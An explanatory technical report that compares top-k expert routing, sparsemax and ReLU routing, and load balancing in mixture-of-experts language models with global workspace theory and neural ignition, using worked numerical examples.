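# Top-k routing, competition for slots and the global workspace in modular neural networks

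## The question and the background it needs

Many artificial neural networks consist of modules, which are parts that have their own parameters or state and can work separately from each other. At certain steps, such a network scores a set of candidates, keeps the k highest-scoring ones and gives the others a weight of exactly zero. Engineers call this top-k selection. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the candidates are parallel sub-networks, or experts, and the selected experts process the current piece of input. In a shared-workspace network, the candidates are modules, and the selected modules write to a small shared memory.

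Global workspace theory describes a roughly similar contest in the brain. The psychologist Bernard Baars published it in 1988 to explain what makes information conscious, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache later turned it into a model of neurons. In the theory, many specialised processes compete, and the one content that wins becomes available to the rest of the brain. Researchers have begun to look for the same arrangement in machines. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) do so in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on Anthropic's language model Claude. But top-k routing and the theory may share only the word "competition". Does keeping the top k candidates and discarding the rest amount to conscious access in the theory's sense, or does it only determine which part of the network will run?

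### Global workspace theory

Baars started from a mismatch between the brain's enormous number of specialised networks and the tiny capacity of consciousness. The networks analyse shapes, regulate body temperature and parse grammar at the same time, mostly without awareness. But *In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars, 1997) points out that people can keep only about seven unrelated items in working memory, or about four if they cannot rehearse them, and that a listener who hears a different story in each ear can follow only one.

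Baars's explanation is that the narrow part gives access to all the rest. He pictured a theatre in which working memory is the stage and attention is a spotlight that lights one spot on it. The actors are possible thoughts, images and sensations, and they compete to get into the light. The audience, sitting in the dark, is made up of unconscious specialists. Whatever happens in the bright spot is broadcast to the whole audience, and each member interprets it in its own way. The picture does not require a single point in the brain where everything comes together, an idea that Baars rejected.

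*How conscious experience and working memory interact* (Baars and Franklin, 2003) describes the contest as implemented in IDA, a software agent that assigned sailors to new tours of duty. Small pieces of code watch for anything relevant or urgent, gather information about it and form coalitions. One coalition gains access to the workspace, and the program broadcasts that coalition's contents, which recruits other pieces of code to act. The pieces of code in the losing coalitions quickly become inactive, but the contents of those coalitions stay in a buffer outside consciousness and can still affect how the program interprets later input.

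Shanahan (2006), in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, compared the workspace to the infrastructure of a communications network, which carries information from some regions to others, and advised against imagining it as a box where the winner goes. The neuronal version of the theory fits that description. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, describe two populations of cells. One makes up the local, specialised processors, and the other consists of neurons with long axons that run to and from many distant processors. These long-axon neurons are densest in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, but no single area contains them all.

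Dehaene and Naccache (2001) proposed that information stays in the processor that already holds it. Workspace neurons amplify that processor's activity, which makes the information available to the other processors in its original format. On this account, activity in the workspace neurons fluctuates, and the current context, goals and rewards favour some patterns over others until one takes hold, without a supervisor choosing it. Capacity is very small, and their 2026 commentary describes a bottleneck that limits attention to one representation at a time.

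Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, distinguished access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning and for guiding speech and action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be in a given state. The comparison with artificial networks concerns only access. On Block's distinction, a network could meet every condition for access and it would still be an open question whether it has experiences.

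### Five marks of ignition

In the neuronal version of the theory, a content enters the workspace abruptly, which Dehaene and his colleagues call ignition. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, reproduced ignition in a computer simulation of spiking neurons, with four levels of brain area, two rival representations at each level, and long-distance connections running both up and down the levels. Together, their simulation and the recordings from living brains provide five signs of ignition.

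1. A threshold on the strength of the stimulus. In the simulation a very short stimulus sent an equally short pulse up through the levels, and nothing more happened. Past a critical duration the activity began to reverberate. Intensity counts as well as duration, according to Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*.
2. An all-or-none outcome. On any one occasion the content gets in or it does not. A stimulus right at the threshold gets in fully on some occasions and fails on others, where a graded system would let it halfway in every time.
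3. Self-amplification and persistence. The higher areas send activity back down to the areas that excited them, and this loop sustained the simulated state for 200 to 300 milliseconds. When Dehaene and Changeux stimulated one local circuit without the long-distance connections, its activity died away almost as soon as the stimulus stopped.
4. Spread to distant processors. The ignited state covered all four levels of the simulation. In people the spread crosses the senses: Mashour and colleagues cite an experiment in which activity in visual areas revealed whether a person had detected a sound.
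5. Exclusion of rivals. The neurons that code for the winning content fire together and the remaining workspace neurons fall silent under inhibition. A simulated state that had already ignited could shut out a new stimulus. Dehaene and Changeux offered this as an explanation of inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task miss something in plain view, even, in one experiment that Dehaene and Naccache discuss in their 2001 paper, a large black circle shown for 700 milliseconds at the centre of gaze.

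Feedback can produce the threshold, the all-or-none outcome and the persistence together, even in a loop with a single unit. Let the unit's activity x lie between 0 and 1, and let its next value be s(10x − 5), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If a stimulus pushes x up to 0.4 and then stops, the activity falls to 0.27, 0.09 and then 0.02. If the stimulus pushes x up to 0.6 instead, the activity rises to 0.73, 0.91 and then 0.98, and stays high after the stimulus has stopped. The threshold is 0.5, and a small difference on either side of it grows into the difference between almost no activity and almost full activity. Dehaene and Naccache used a similar sigmoid equation, with noise added, for the small network in their 2001 paper. The noise explains why the same weak stimulus had different effects on different runs.

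Does the human brain do this? In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) played twenty people French vowels in continuous noise, at levels around the point where the vowels become audible. The participants identified each vowel and rated how clearly they had heard it, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity.

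The average response could not show whether the brain responds in degrees or switches between two states. If the same faint vowel is played ten times, the average is 0.5 whether the brain responds at half strength every time or fully five times and not at all the other five. The standard deviation, however, is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A brain with two distinct states should therefore respond most variably at the threshold and more steadily to sounds well above or below it.

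Sergent and colleagues found that peak in variability, but it emerged only about 250 to 300 milliseconds after the vowel began. Before then, a model in which the response grows smoothly with the strength of the sound fitted the recordings better. The two-state model fitted clearly better for most of the period from 250 to 700 milliseconds. The participants' ratings at threshold also fell into two groups, one near zero and one above 50 per cent. The peak appeared again when participants listened without a task involving the sounds, so the need to decide on an answer cannot have produced it.

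This is good evidence for the all-or-none mark, but Dehaene (2026), in the Collège de France lecture *L’ignition, une signature cérébrale de l’accès à la conscience*, called the all-or-none separation "true only in first approximation". An unnoticed stimulus may pass through nearly all the same stages of processing as a seen one, with a smaller and shorter response. Ignition adds a fast divergence between the two paths. Researchers also disagree about which scalp wave marks the event. Mashour and colleagues treat as unresolved whether it is the P3b, a late positive wave, or a negative wave that peaks at around 260 milliseconds. An artificial network has no such waves, so the dispute matters little here. Experimenters can measure the distribution of responses to the same borderline input in both brains and machines.

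### The parts of a network

Most of the networks compared with the theory in this report are transformers or close relatives. Transformers are the design behind today's large language models. Six terms are enough to understand how these networks work.

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, such as (1, 2). Neural networks represent information as vectors, usually with hundreds or thousands of entries. They often compare two vectors by their dot product, which is found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The dot product of (1, 2) and (3, 1) is 3 + 2 = 5, a fairly strong match, while that of (1, 2) and (2, −1) is 2 − 2 = 0, which is no match.

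A layer is one step of computation that turns input vectors into new vectors using numbers the network learned in training. For example, a very small layer might receive (1, 2), compute the sum, 3, and the difference, −1, then replace the negative result with zero and output (3, 0). Large models stack dozens of layers.

A token is a unit of input. A language model might split "unbroken" into the tokens "un" and "broken", and an image model uses square patches of the picture as its tokens. Each token enters the network as a vector.

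Softmax turns a list of scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Even a very low score gets some weight. Competition through softmax is therefore called soft competition, because weak candidates keep a small influence, whereas top-k selection would remove them.

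Attention lets one token's position take in information from others. In "The cup broke because it fell", the network computes a query vector from "it" and a key vector from each token that "it" can draw on. The dot product of the query with each key gives that token's score. If we consider only three of the words, and the scores are 2 for "cup", 1 for "broke" and 0 for "because", softmax turns them into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then multiplies each token's value vector, which carries its content, by its weight and adds the results. If the values are (1, 0) for "cup", (0, 1) for "broke" and (0, 0) for "because", the position of "it" receives (0.67, 0.24), which comes mostly from "cup".

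The residual stream is a vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. If the stream at the token "it" is (1, 0) and an attention layer adds (0.5, 2), the next layer reads (1.5, 2). If that layer then adds (−0.5, 1), the stream becomes (1, 3). Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, a late layer can still read what an early one contributed, unless something in between has cancelled it. Each position has its own stream, and in a standard transformer only attention moves information between positions.

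### Three questions for every architecture

"Competition" covers very different arrangements. When a taxi firm sends the nearest free car to a caller, the winning driver gets the job and the other drivers learn nothing about the passenger. A newspaper that prints one letter out of hundreds also holds a contest, but the winning letter reaches the paper's readers, including the people whose letters it turned down.

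In global workspace theory, specialised processes compete, alone or in coalitions, for a workspace that can hold very little. In Shanahan's formulation, the winning coalition broadcasts to all the specialists, including those that lost. Whether a top-k step in an artificial network works similarly depends on what competes, what it competes for, and what the winner gets.

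## What top-k selection does to a set of scores

The arithmetic of top-k selection is the same whether the candidates are experts, tokens or modules. The losers get a weight of zero, and the winners' weights depend on their scores. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, define the weight of a selected candidate i as

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

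where sᵢ is the candidate's score and the sum runs over the k selected candidates. In other words, it is a softmax over the winners alone. The network multiplies each winner's output by its weight and adds the results.

Suppose candidates A, B, C and D score 2.0, 1.1, 1.0 and −0.5, and k is 2. Top-k selection keeps A and B. Raising e to their scores gives 7.39 and 3.00, and dividing each by the total, 10.39, gives weights of 0.711 and 0.289. C gets a weight of 0, although it scored only 0.1 less than B. A full softmax over all four candidates would give weights of 0.539, 0.219, 0.198 and 0.044.

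Some networks apply softmax to all the scores before selecting. A and B then keep their weights of 0.539 and 0.219, which add up to only 0.758. If the network rescales them to add up to 1, they become 0.711 and 0.289 again. *Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens* (2025) proves that this always happens. Both weights are divided by the same full-softmax total, so it cancels when they are rescaled. The order therefore affects the weights only if the network skips the rescaling.

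Top-k selection can discard a large share of the weight that a full softmax assigns. In *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026) trained a language model with 27 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and k set to 2. On average, 66 per cent of the softmax weight fell on experts that the model then discarded.

### Why the output jumps

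If C's score rises from 1.0 to 1.2, C overtakes B. The router now selects A and C, with weights of 0.690 and 0.310, and B's weight drops from 0.289 to zero. Under a full softmax, B's weight would drop only from 0.219 to 0.210.

When C's score rises past B's at 1.1, B's weight drops from 0.289 to 0 and C's rises from 0 to 0.289 all at once, while A's weight stays the same. The output therefore changes by 0.289 times the difference between C's output and B's. If B's output is (1, 0) and C's is (0, 1), the change is 0.289 × (−1, 1), or (−0.289, 0.289). A smaller movement in C's score causes the same jump, as long as the score still crosses 1.1. The jump disappears only if B and C produce the same output.

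An example in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo, 2026) shows how far the hard and soft versions can diverge. Two candidates have fixed outputs of +1 and −1, and the weight of the +1 candidate is 1/2 + (θ²/4) sin(x/θ), where x is the input and θ is a learned number. With θ = 0.1, that weight stays within 0.0025 of one half, so the soft mixture stays within 0.005 of zero. Top-1 selection on the same weights switches between +1 and −1 as x varies.

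A single comparison of scores is enough to produce these jumps, with no feedback or memory, though recurrent circuits can compute the same selection.

### How far an input is from a jump

When the k-th highest score is well above the next one, the input can change a little without changing which scores are selected. Let g be the gap between those two scores. If every score moves by less than g/2, the selected scores all stay above the midpoint of the gap and the rest stay below it, so the selection does not change.

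Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2026) prove this for the softmax probabilities in *ReMoE*, and the same argument works for the scores themselves. They were retraining routers so that small devices could reuse experts already in memory, and they wanted to know when a slightly altered router would still choose the same experts. In the example with A, B, C and D, g is 0.1 and the midpoint is 1.05, so A and B stay selected as long as every score moves by less than 0.05. Larger movements do not always change the selection. If all four scores rose by 10, A and B would still be selected.

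Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, analyze how much of the space of possible inputs lies close to a tie. They describe flat walls that divide this space into regions, each with its own set of winners. On a wall, one winner ties with one loser. Walls meet at edges and corners, where three or more candidates tie at once. They measured the volume of a thin band of width ε around the ties, inside a ball of radius R. Each additional tied candidate multiplies that volume by about ε/R, apart from a constant that depends on the router and the number of dimensions. If ε/R is 0.01, the band around three-way ties has on the order of a hundredth of the volume of the band around two-way ties, ignoring that constant.

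Tran Huu and colleagues also proved that, with probability 1, an input drifting at random will eventually hit a wall and the first tie it meets will involve only two candidates. The usual change is therefore the one in the worked example, where one candidate replaces another. It can take a long time, however. The chance of hitting a wall within one unit of time is guaranteed to be at least 32 per cent if the nearest wall is one standard deviation of drift away, but only at least 0.3 per cent if it is three away. The proof assumes random drift, and they point out that a deliberate attack on the network could behave differently.

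The jumps also occur in trained networks. In an image classifier with 32 experts per layer and k set to 4, Tran Huu and colleagues moved an input across a wall in smaller and smaller steps, and the difference in output did not shrink towards zero. They had searched for walls with large jumps, so we cannot tell from this experiment how big a typical jump is.

Their remedy is to make the swap gradual. An unselected expert whose score is within ε of the k-th score gets a small weight that grows as the gap narrows. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, this reduced a language model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, from 35.52 to 34.35 (lower is better). The smoothed model used an average of 2.5 experts per token instead of 2, which might account for some of the gain. Another version, which phased out the smoothing during training and finished with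 ordinary top-2 selection, still reached 34.62. It kept more than three quarters of the improvement while using only two experts, which suggests that smoothing mainly makes the network easier to train.

In *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied k during training to make the cutoff between selected and unselected experts less sharp. They drew k at random from 6 to 10 for each token, with 8 the most likely value, and fixed it at 8 in the finished model. With their settings, the expert ranked eighth is selected about 65 per cent of the time during training and the expert ranked ninth about 35 per cent, compared with 100 and 0 per cent for a fixed k of 8. The average score on nine benchmarks rose from 30.57 to 31.41 for one model and from 56.42 to 58.44 for a larger one.

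Chai and colleagues compared the selections of a model trained this way with those of a model trained at a fixed k. The top-ranked expert differed for 13.62 per cent of tokens, and 7.08 per cent of the selected set differed, or about 0.57 of an expert out of eight. Smoothing mostly reordered the selected experts and replaced few of them. The two models were trained separately, so the percentages do not measure how often a small change to an input would alter the selection in either one.

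### Relative and absolute tests

Top-k selection compares candidates only with each other. If all four scores are multiplied by 0.01, they become 0.020, 0.011, 0.010 and −0.005, and A and B still win. B's weight rises from 0.289 to 0.498, because the two winning scores are now almost equal. The router that Brogueira and colleagues describe computes each score as a weighted sum of the input's entries, with no constant added, so an input a hundred times weaker produces scores a hundred times smaller. Subtracting 100 from every original score would change neither the winners nor their weights.

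Top-k selection on its own always selects k candidates, whatever the input. In global workspace theory, by contrast, a weak stimulus may not enter the workspace at all. In Dehaene and Changeux's simulation, for example, a stimulus that was too short produced no lasting activity.

Letting the number of winners vary does not solve the problem by itself. Top-p selection, which Ghosh and colleagues also analyse, keeps the smallest group of candidates whose full-softmax weights add up to at least p. With p = 0.7, it selects A and B from the original scores but A, B and C from the faint ones, so the weaker input has more winners. Sparsemax, an alternative to softmax, subtracts the same amount from every score and replaces negative results with zero, with the amount set so that the resulting weights add up to 1. For the original scores the amount is 1.05, which gives A a weight of 0.95, B a weight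 of 0.05 and the others zero. B would drop out if A's lead over it reached 1, but at least one winner always remains because the weights must add up to 1.

An absolute threshold removes that guarantee. *ReMoE* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2024) replaces top-k selection with ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A, B and C would get weights of 2.0, 1.1 and 1.0, and D would get zero. If every score were negative, no candidate would take part. The output also no longer jumps when a candidate drops out, because the candidate's weight shrinks to zero first. For the faint input, A, B and C still get through, but with weights of 0.020, 0.011 and 0.010. A threshold of 0.5 would exclude all three.

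The drawback is that the candidates no longer compete, since each one passes or fails on its own score regardless of the others. The amount of computation also varies from token to token. Wang and colleagues controlled the average with a penalty on the weights, multiplying its strength by 1.2 whenever too many experts were active and dividing it by 1.2 whenever too few were.

A null option, which is an extra candidate whose output is zero, keeps the competition but allows an empty result. If it takes a place, no real candidate gets that place, so with k = 2 the network needs two null options to leave both places empty. If each has a fixed score of 0.5, both lose to A and B in the original example, and both win when the input is a hundred times weaker. Their scores must not shrink with the input, because the test would then be purely relative. Chai and colleagues mention several existing designs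 with experts that do little or no computation, which let the number of working experts vary in a similar way.

The table gives the weights of A, B, C and D under each rule. The top-p weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

| Rule | Original scores | Scores × 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 | 0.711, 0.289, 0, 0 | 0.502, 0.498, 0, 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.7 | 0.711, 0.289, 0, 0 | 0.335, 0.332, 0.332, 0 |
| Sparsemax | 0.95, 0.05, 0, 0 | 0.261, 0.252, 0.251, 0.236 |
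| ReLU | 2.0, 1.1, 1.0, 0 | 0.020, 0.011, 0.010, 0 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 2.0, 1.1, 1.0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Top-2 with two null options at 0.5 | 0.711, 0.289, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

But a rule that allows fewer than k winners may rarely produce fewer. Brogueira and colleagues trained four language models with k = 2 that differed only in how they turned scores into weights. One used 1.5-entmax, a compromise between softmax and sparsemax that gives the runner-up a weight of zero when the leader's score is at least 2 higher. In the softmax model, 7.8 per cent of leads were that large. The entmax model learned scores that were much closer together and dropped the runner-up in only 0.05 per cent of cases. Sparsemax and a related function, normmax, both drop the runner-up at a lead of 1, but the sparsemax model did so in 6.9 per cent of cases and the normmax model in 21.3 per cent, so the difference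 must come from the scores each model learned. A null option probably carries the same risk, because training could push the real candidates' scores so high that the null option never wins.

### Training candidates that lose

Training adjusts each of a network's parameters according to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes as that parameter changes. When a winner's score rises, the mixed output moves towards that winner's output at a rate equal to the winner's weight times the difference between the two outputs. Training therefore raises the score if this move would reduce the error.

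The gradient is zero for a score that isn't selected. If C's score rises from 1.00 to 1.01, its weight stays at zero and the output doesn't change, so the gradient gives no information about whether C would have done better than B. It also doesn't reflect the jump in the output at 1.1, because it measures the slope only at the current score. If the network applies softmax before selection and doesn't rescale the selected weights, C's score does have a small effect, because it adds to the total that divides the weights of A and B. Even then, the gradient contains no information about what C would have produced.

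With k = 1, the winning score can also lose its gradient. The softmax of a single score is always 1, so when softmax follows selection, changing the score has no effect, as *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024) points out. Networks that select one expert therefore apply softmax before selection and leave the weight unscaled. For larger k, *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters* (2025) found that the two orders performed about equally well in standard models, but that selecting before softmax was clearly better in models with many small experts.

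Because unselected candidates receive no gradient, one that rarely wins gets little training and can keep losing. *ProbMoE* (2026) describes how this concentrates the work on a few experts while the network hardly explores other combinations. Many language models add a second training goal that rewards an even spread of tokens across experts. Brogueira and colleagues point out that this goal uses the full softmax weights, so its gradient also reaches the experts that were not selected. That gradient encourages the network to use experts more evenly, but it contains no information about which unselected experts would have reduced the error.

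Brogueira and colleagues also ran their trained models with eight experts per token instead of the two used in training. The softmax model's prediction error rose by 0.58 nats, a large increase from about 3.2, plausibly because training on the language task had never adjusted the weights of experts outside the top two. The error of the sparsemax model, which gave most of the six extra experts a weight of zero, rose by only 0.02 nats.

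The straight-through method is one way to reach the unselected candidates. As *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes it, the network selects as usual when it computes the output but calculates the gradients as if no selection had taken place, so every candidate's weight receives a gradient. But the gradient for C depends on C's output, so the network must either run C after all, which defeats the purpose of selecting, or estimate what C would have produced. Chai and colleagues describe DefaultMoE, which uses a running average of each expert's earlier outputs as the estimate.

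Other methods occasionally select candidates that plain top-k would reject. Noisy top-k adds random numbers to the scores, so a candidate just below the cut sometimes gets in, and Chai and colleagues do something similar by varying k. *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* (2026) instead treats the whole set of k selected candidates as a random draw. Training makes sets that led to good results more likely and those that led to bad results less likely. The resulting gradient is correct on average, although the part that comes from the draw relies on a single sample each time.

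Chai and colleagues compared several of these methods in a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and ran every version with k fixed at 8 after training. Ordinary top-8 training gave an error of 2.6465 on held-out text. DefaultMoE reduced it to 2.6399, noisy top-k to 2.6252 and varying k to 2.6085. Randomly disturbing the experts' activations raised the error to 2.6671, so randomness in general does not explain the gains. The differences are modest, and varying k, which did best, is the researchers' own method, but all three methods that gave unselected experts some feedback did better than ordinary training.

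ReLU routing removes the jump, but an expert with a negative score still gets no gradient from that token. The early phase of training helps with this, because the penalty on the weights is tiny at first and each expert processes more than half of the tokens. All the experts therefore get some training before the penalty grows and most of them become inactive. This early phase and the drop in active experts that follows take only about 100 steps in total. Wang and colleagues reported that ReLU routing had an average accuracy of 40.03 per cent on seven tasks, compared with 39.67 per cent for standard top-k routing.

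## Experts competing for a token

In each layer of a standard transformer, a feed-forward network follows the attention step and processes each token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network with several parallel ones, the experts, and adds a router that chooses k of them for each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the combined output of the experts as

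y = Σᵢ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h)

where h is the token's vector, Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, gᵢ(h) is that expert's weight, and the sum runs over the k experts with the highest scores. The layer then adds y to the token's residual stream.

Suppose a layer has eight experts, k is 2 and the token's vector is (1, 2). The router has learned one vector for each expert, and the expert's score is the dot product of that vector with the token's. If the vector for expert 2 is (1, 0.5), its score is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0. Let the scores of experts 1 to 8 be 0.9, 2.0, −0.4, 1.0, −0.6, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Experts 2 and 6 have the highest scores, so only they run, and a softmax over their two scores gives them weights of 0.690 and 0.310. If expert 2 outputs (2, 0) and expert 6 outputs (−1, 1), the weighted sum is 0.690 × (2, 0) + 0.310 × (−1, 1) = (1.07, 0.31). Adding this to the residual stream changes it from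 (1, 2) to (2.07, 2.31), and the next layer, which has its own router and experts, takes the new vector as input.

The router computes all the scores before any expert runs, so a score can only predict how useful an expert will be. In Baars and Franklin's IDA, by contrast, pieces of code first gathered information and then competed to have it broadcast.

Transformers usually rescale a token's vector to a standard size before it reaches the router, a step that the example leaves out. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes this step in Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After rescaling, two vectors that point in the same direction get almost the same scores, even if one was originally a hundred times longer. The router can therefore respond to the kind of content a token carries but hardly at all to its overall strength. In the brain, the strength of a stimulus helps determine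 whether it reaches the workspace.

### From a few experts to hundreds

Robert Jacobs and colleagues introduced mixtures of experts in 1991. In the classical version, described by He and colleagues, every expert processes every input and a softmax decides how much each one contributes, so the competition is soft. Noam Shazeer and colleagues made the competition hard in 2017 by running only the k top-scoring experts, which let a network have far more experts without more computation per input. The Switch Transformer then reduced k to 1. One version has eight experts per layer, according to *GW-MoE* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a way to train such models that draws on global workspace theory.

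Limiting the number of winners saves computation without, in principle, reducing what the network can approximate. He and colleagues prove that even if k is fixed and each expert always gives the same output, a network with enough experts can approximate any bounded continuous function as closely as desired.

Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), selects two of eight experts for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its size as 47 billion parameters, of which only 13 billion are active for any one token. The six idle experts account for the other 34 billion, or about 5.7 billion each across all layers.

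Later models have many more experts, and each one is smaller. Splitting each of eight experts into four and raising k from 2 to 8 keeps the work per token the same but increases the number of possible selections from 28 to 10,518,300. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) credits this change to DeepSeekMoE, a 2024 design from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeekMoE also added shared experts, which process every token without competing. They supply what all tokens need, so the routed experts, which do compete, are less likely to duplicate one another.

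The table shows the configurations of several open-weight models. The figures for the 2026 models come from the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the model cards *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI) and *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603* (Mistral AI). The exception is the shared-expert figure for Mistral's model, which comes from vLLM's deployment guide *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Share selected | Shared experts |
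|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 25% | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (2025) | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | 0 |
| Mistral Small 4 (2026) | 128 | 4 | 3.1% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 256 | 6 | 2.3% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 384 | 6 | 1.6% | 1 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 896 | 16 | 1.8% | 2 |

Developers have been enlarging the pool of experts from one model generation to the next. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 256 routed experts for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi K2, the predecessors of two models in the table. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an increase from 128 to 320 routed experts, alongside one shared expert.

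In some mixture-of-experts layers, experts don't compete for tokens. The first three layers of both DeepSeek-V4 models use a fixed formula to assign experts based on the token's identity, so a given token goes to the same experts in every sentence. The later layers use learned scores.

Even where experts do compete, the lowest-ranked winners may add little. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports a test on 2,000 questions of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which normally runs ten routed experts per token. Accuracy was 88.90 per cent with five experts and the best of several settings, compared with 89.45 per cent with all ten, a difference that could be due to chance.

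### Keeping the experts equally busy

Experts that rarely win get little training, and uneven use also wastes hardware. Large models spread their experts over many processors. According to *GC-MoE K3*, if Kimi K3 is spread over 32 processors, each holds 28 of the 896 routed experts in a layer. If most tokens need experts on the same processor, the other 31 have to wait for it. Some systems limit how many tokens an expert may accept, but most developers also train the router to spread tokens evenly.

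The older method adds a penalty, called an auxiliary loss, to the error that training tries to reduce. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, give the version used in the Switch Transformer:

penalty = α M Σᵢ fᵢ pᵢ

Here M is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives expert i, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Ternovtsii and Bilak set α to 0.05.

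Suppose there are eight experts, k = 1, and the average probabilities match the fractions. If every expert receives an eighth of the tokens, the sum is 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8, and multiplying by M gives 1. If one expert receives half the tokens and the other seven share the rest equally, the result is 2.29. If one expert receives every token, it is 8. Training lowers the penalty by lowering the scores of the busiest experts.

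The router is now trained to reduce both the language error and the penalty, and these aims can conflict. When the best expert for a token is already popular, sending the token there lowers the language error but raises the penalty. A strong penalty can therefore make the model worse at predicting text, while a weak one may leave the experts unbalanced.

The newer method adds an adjustable number, called a bias, to each expert's score. After each training step, it lowers the bias of every overused expert by a fixed amount and raises that of every underused expert. *DeepSeek-V4* sets the amount at 0.001. The bias affects only which experts are selected. In Kimi K3, for example, the router passes each score through a sigmoid, adds the bias, selects the top 16 experts and calculates their weights from the sigmoid scores without the bias.

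In the earlier example, the sigmoid turns the scores of experts 2, 6 and 4 into 0.881, 0.769 and 0.731, so experts 2 and 6 win. Suppose that expert 6 has been getting too many tokens and expert 4 too few. Each training step lowers the score used to select expert 6 by 0.001 and raises expert 4's by the same amount, so expert 4 overtakes expert 6 after 19 steps if the original scores haven't changed. Expert 4's weight still depends on its original score of 0.731, which gives weights of 0.454 for expert 4 and 0.546 for expert 2.

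Bias adjustment has not entirely replaced the penalty. DeepSeek-V4 keeps a slight one, with a strength of 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. Bias adjustment is also sensitive to step size, since small steps correct an imbalance slowly and large ones may overshoot. Kimi K3 avoids fixed steps with a method called Quantile Balancing, which, according to Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), works out the allocation directly from the quantiles of the router's scores. A quantile is the value that a given share of a list exceeds. With 16 of 896 experts chosen for each token, an equal share is 1.8 per cent of the tokens, so each expert's cutoff should be roughly the score that 1.8 per cent of tokens exceed for that expert.

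Whichever method they use, developers train these models towards equal use of the experts. Global workspace theory has no equivalent, since a workspace is supposed to admit content because it is important. If a workspace adjusted a bias for each specialist as DeepSeek-V4 does for each expert, each win would make a specialist that detects danger less likely to win again, until it won no more often than the others, however dangerous the surroundings were.

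But balancing applies to averages over many tokens. An expert can win every token of one kind and no others, and still have the right total if that kind makes up the right share of the text. How well an expert fits the token can therefore decide most individual contests. The bias matters when scores are close, and an expert may then win partly because it was underused during training. This remains true in the finished model, which keeps the biases.

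How much experts specialise also depends on the number of tokens over which developers balance the load. If a model must balance its experts within each short batch of text, a batch of only computer code has to use all of them, so none can specialise in code. Balancing over a much larger and more varied batch removes that obstacle. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) cites evidence that experts specialise more under this wider balancing. Qwen3 balances the load this way and has no shared experts, so commonly needed abilities must develop among the routed ones.

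DeepSeek's engineers also found that sudden jumps in the training error always coincided with extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and routing seemed to make those values worse. When the error jumped, they returned to a slightly earlier point in training and for a while chose experts using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters, which stopped the jumps. The feedback between routing and extreme values is a kind of self-amplification, but it builds up over successive training steps, whereas ignition amplifies a single stimulus within a fraction of a second.

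### What the experts specialise in

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used automated methods to interpret hundreds of experts and found that most carried out narrow linguistic or semantic tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Most were not specialists in a broad field such as biology or law, as the word "expert" suggests, nor were they simple detectors of particular tokens. Neurons inside the experts also responded to fewer unrelated things than neurons in ordinary feed-forward networks, and the gap grew as the routing selected a smaller share of the experts.

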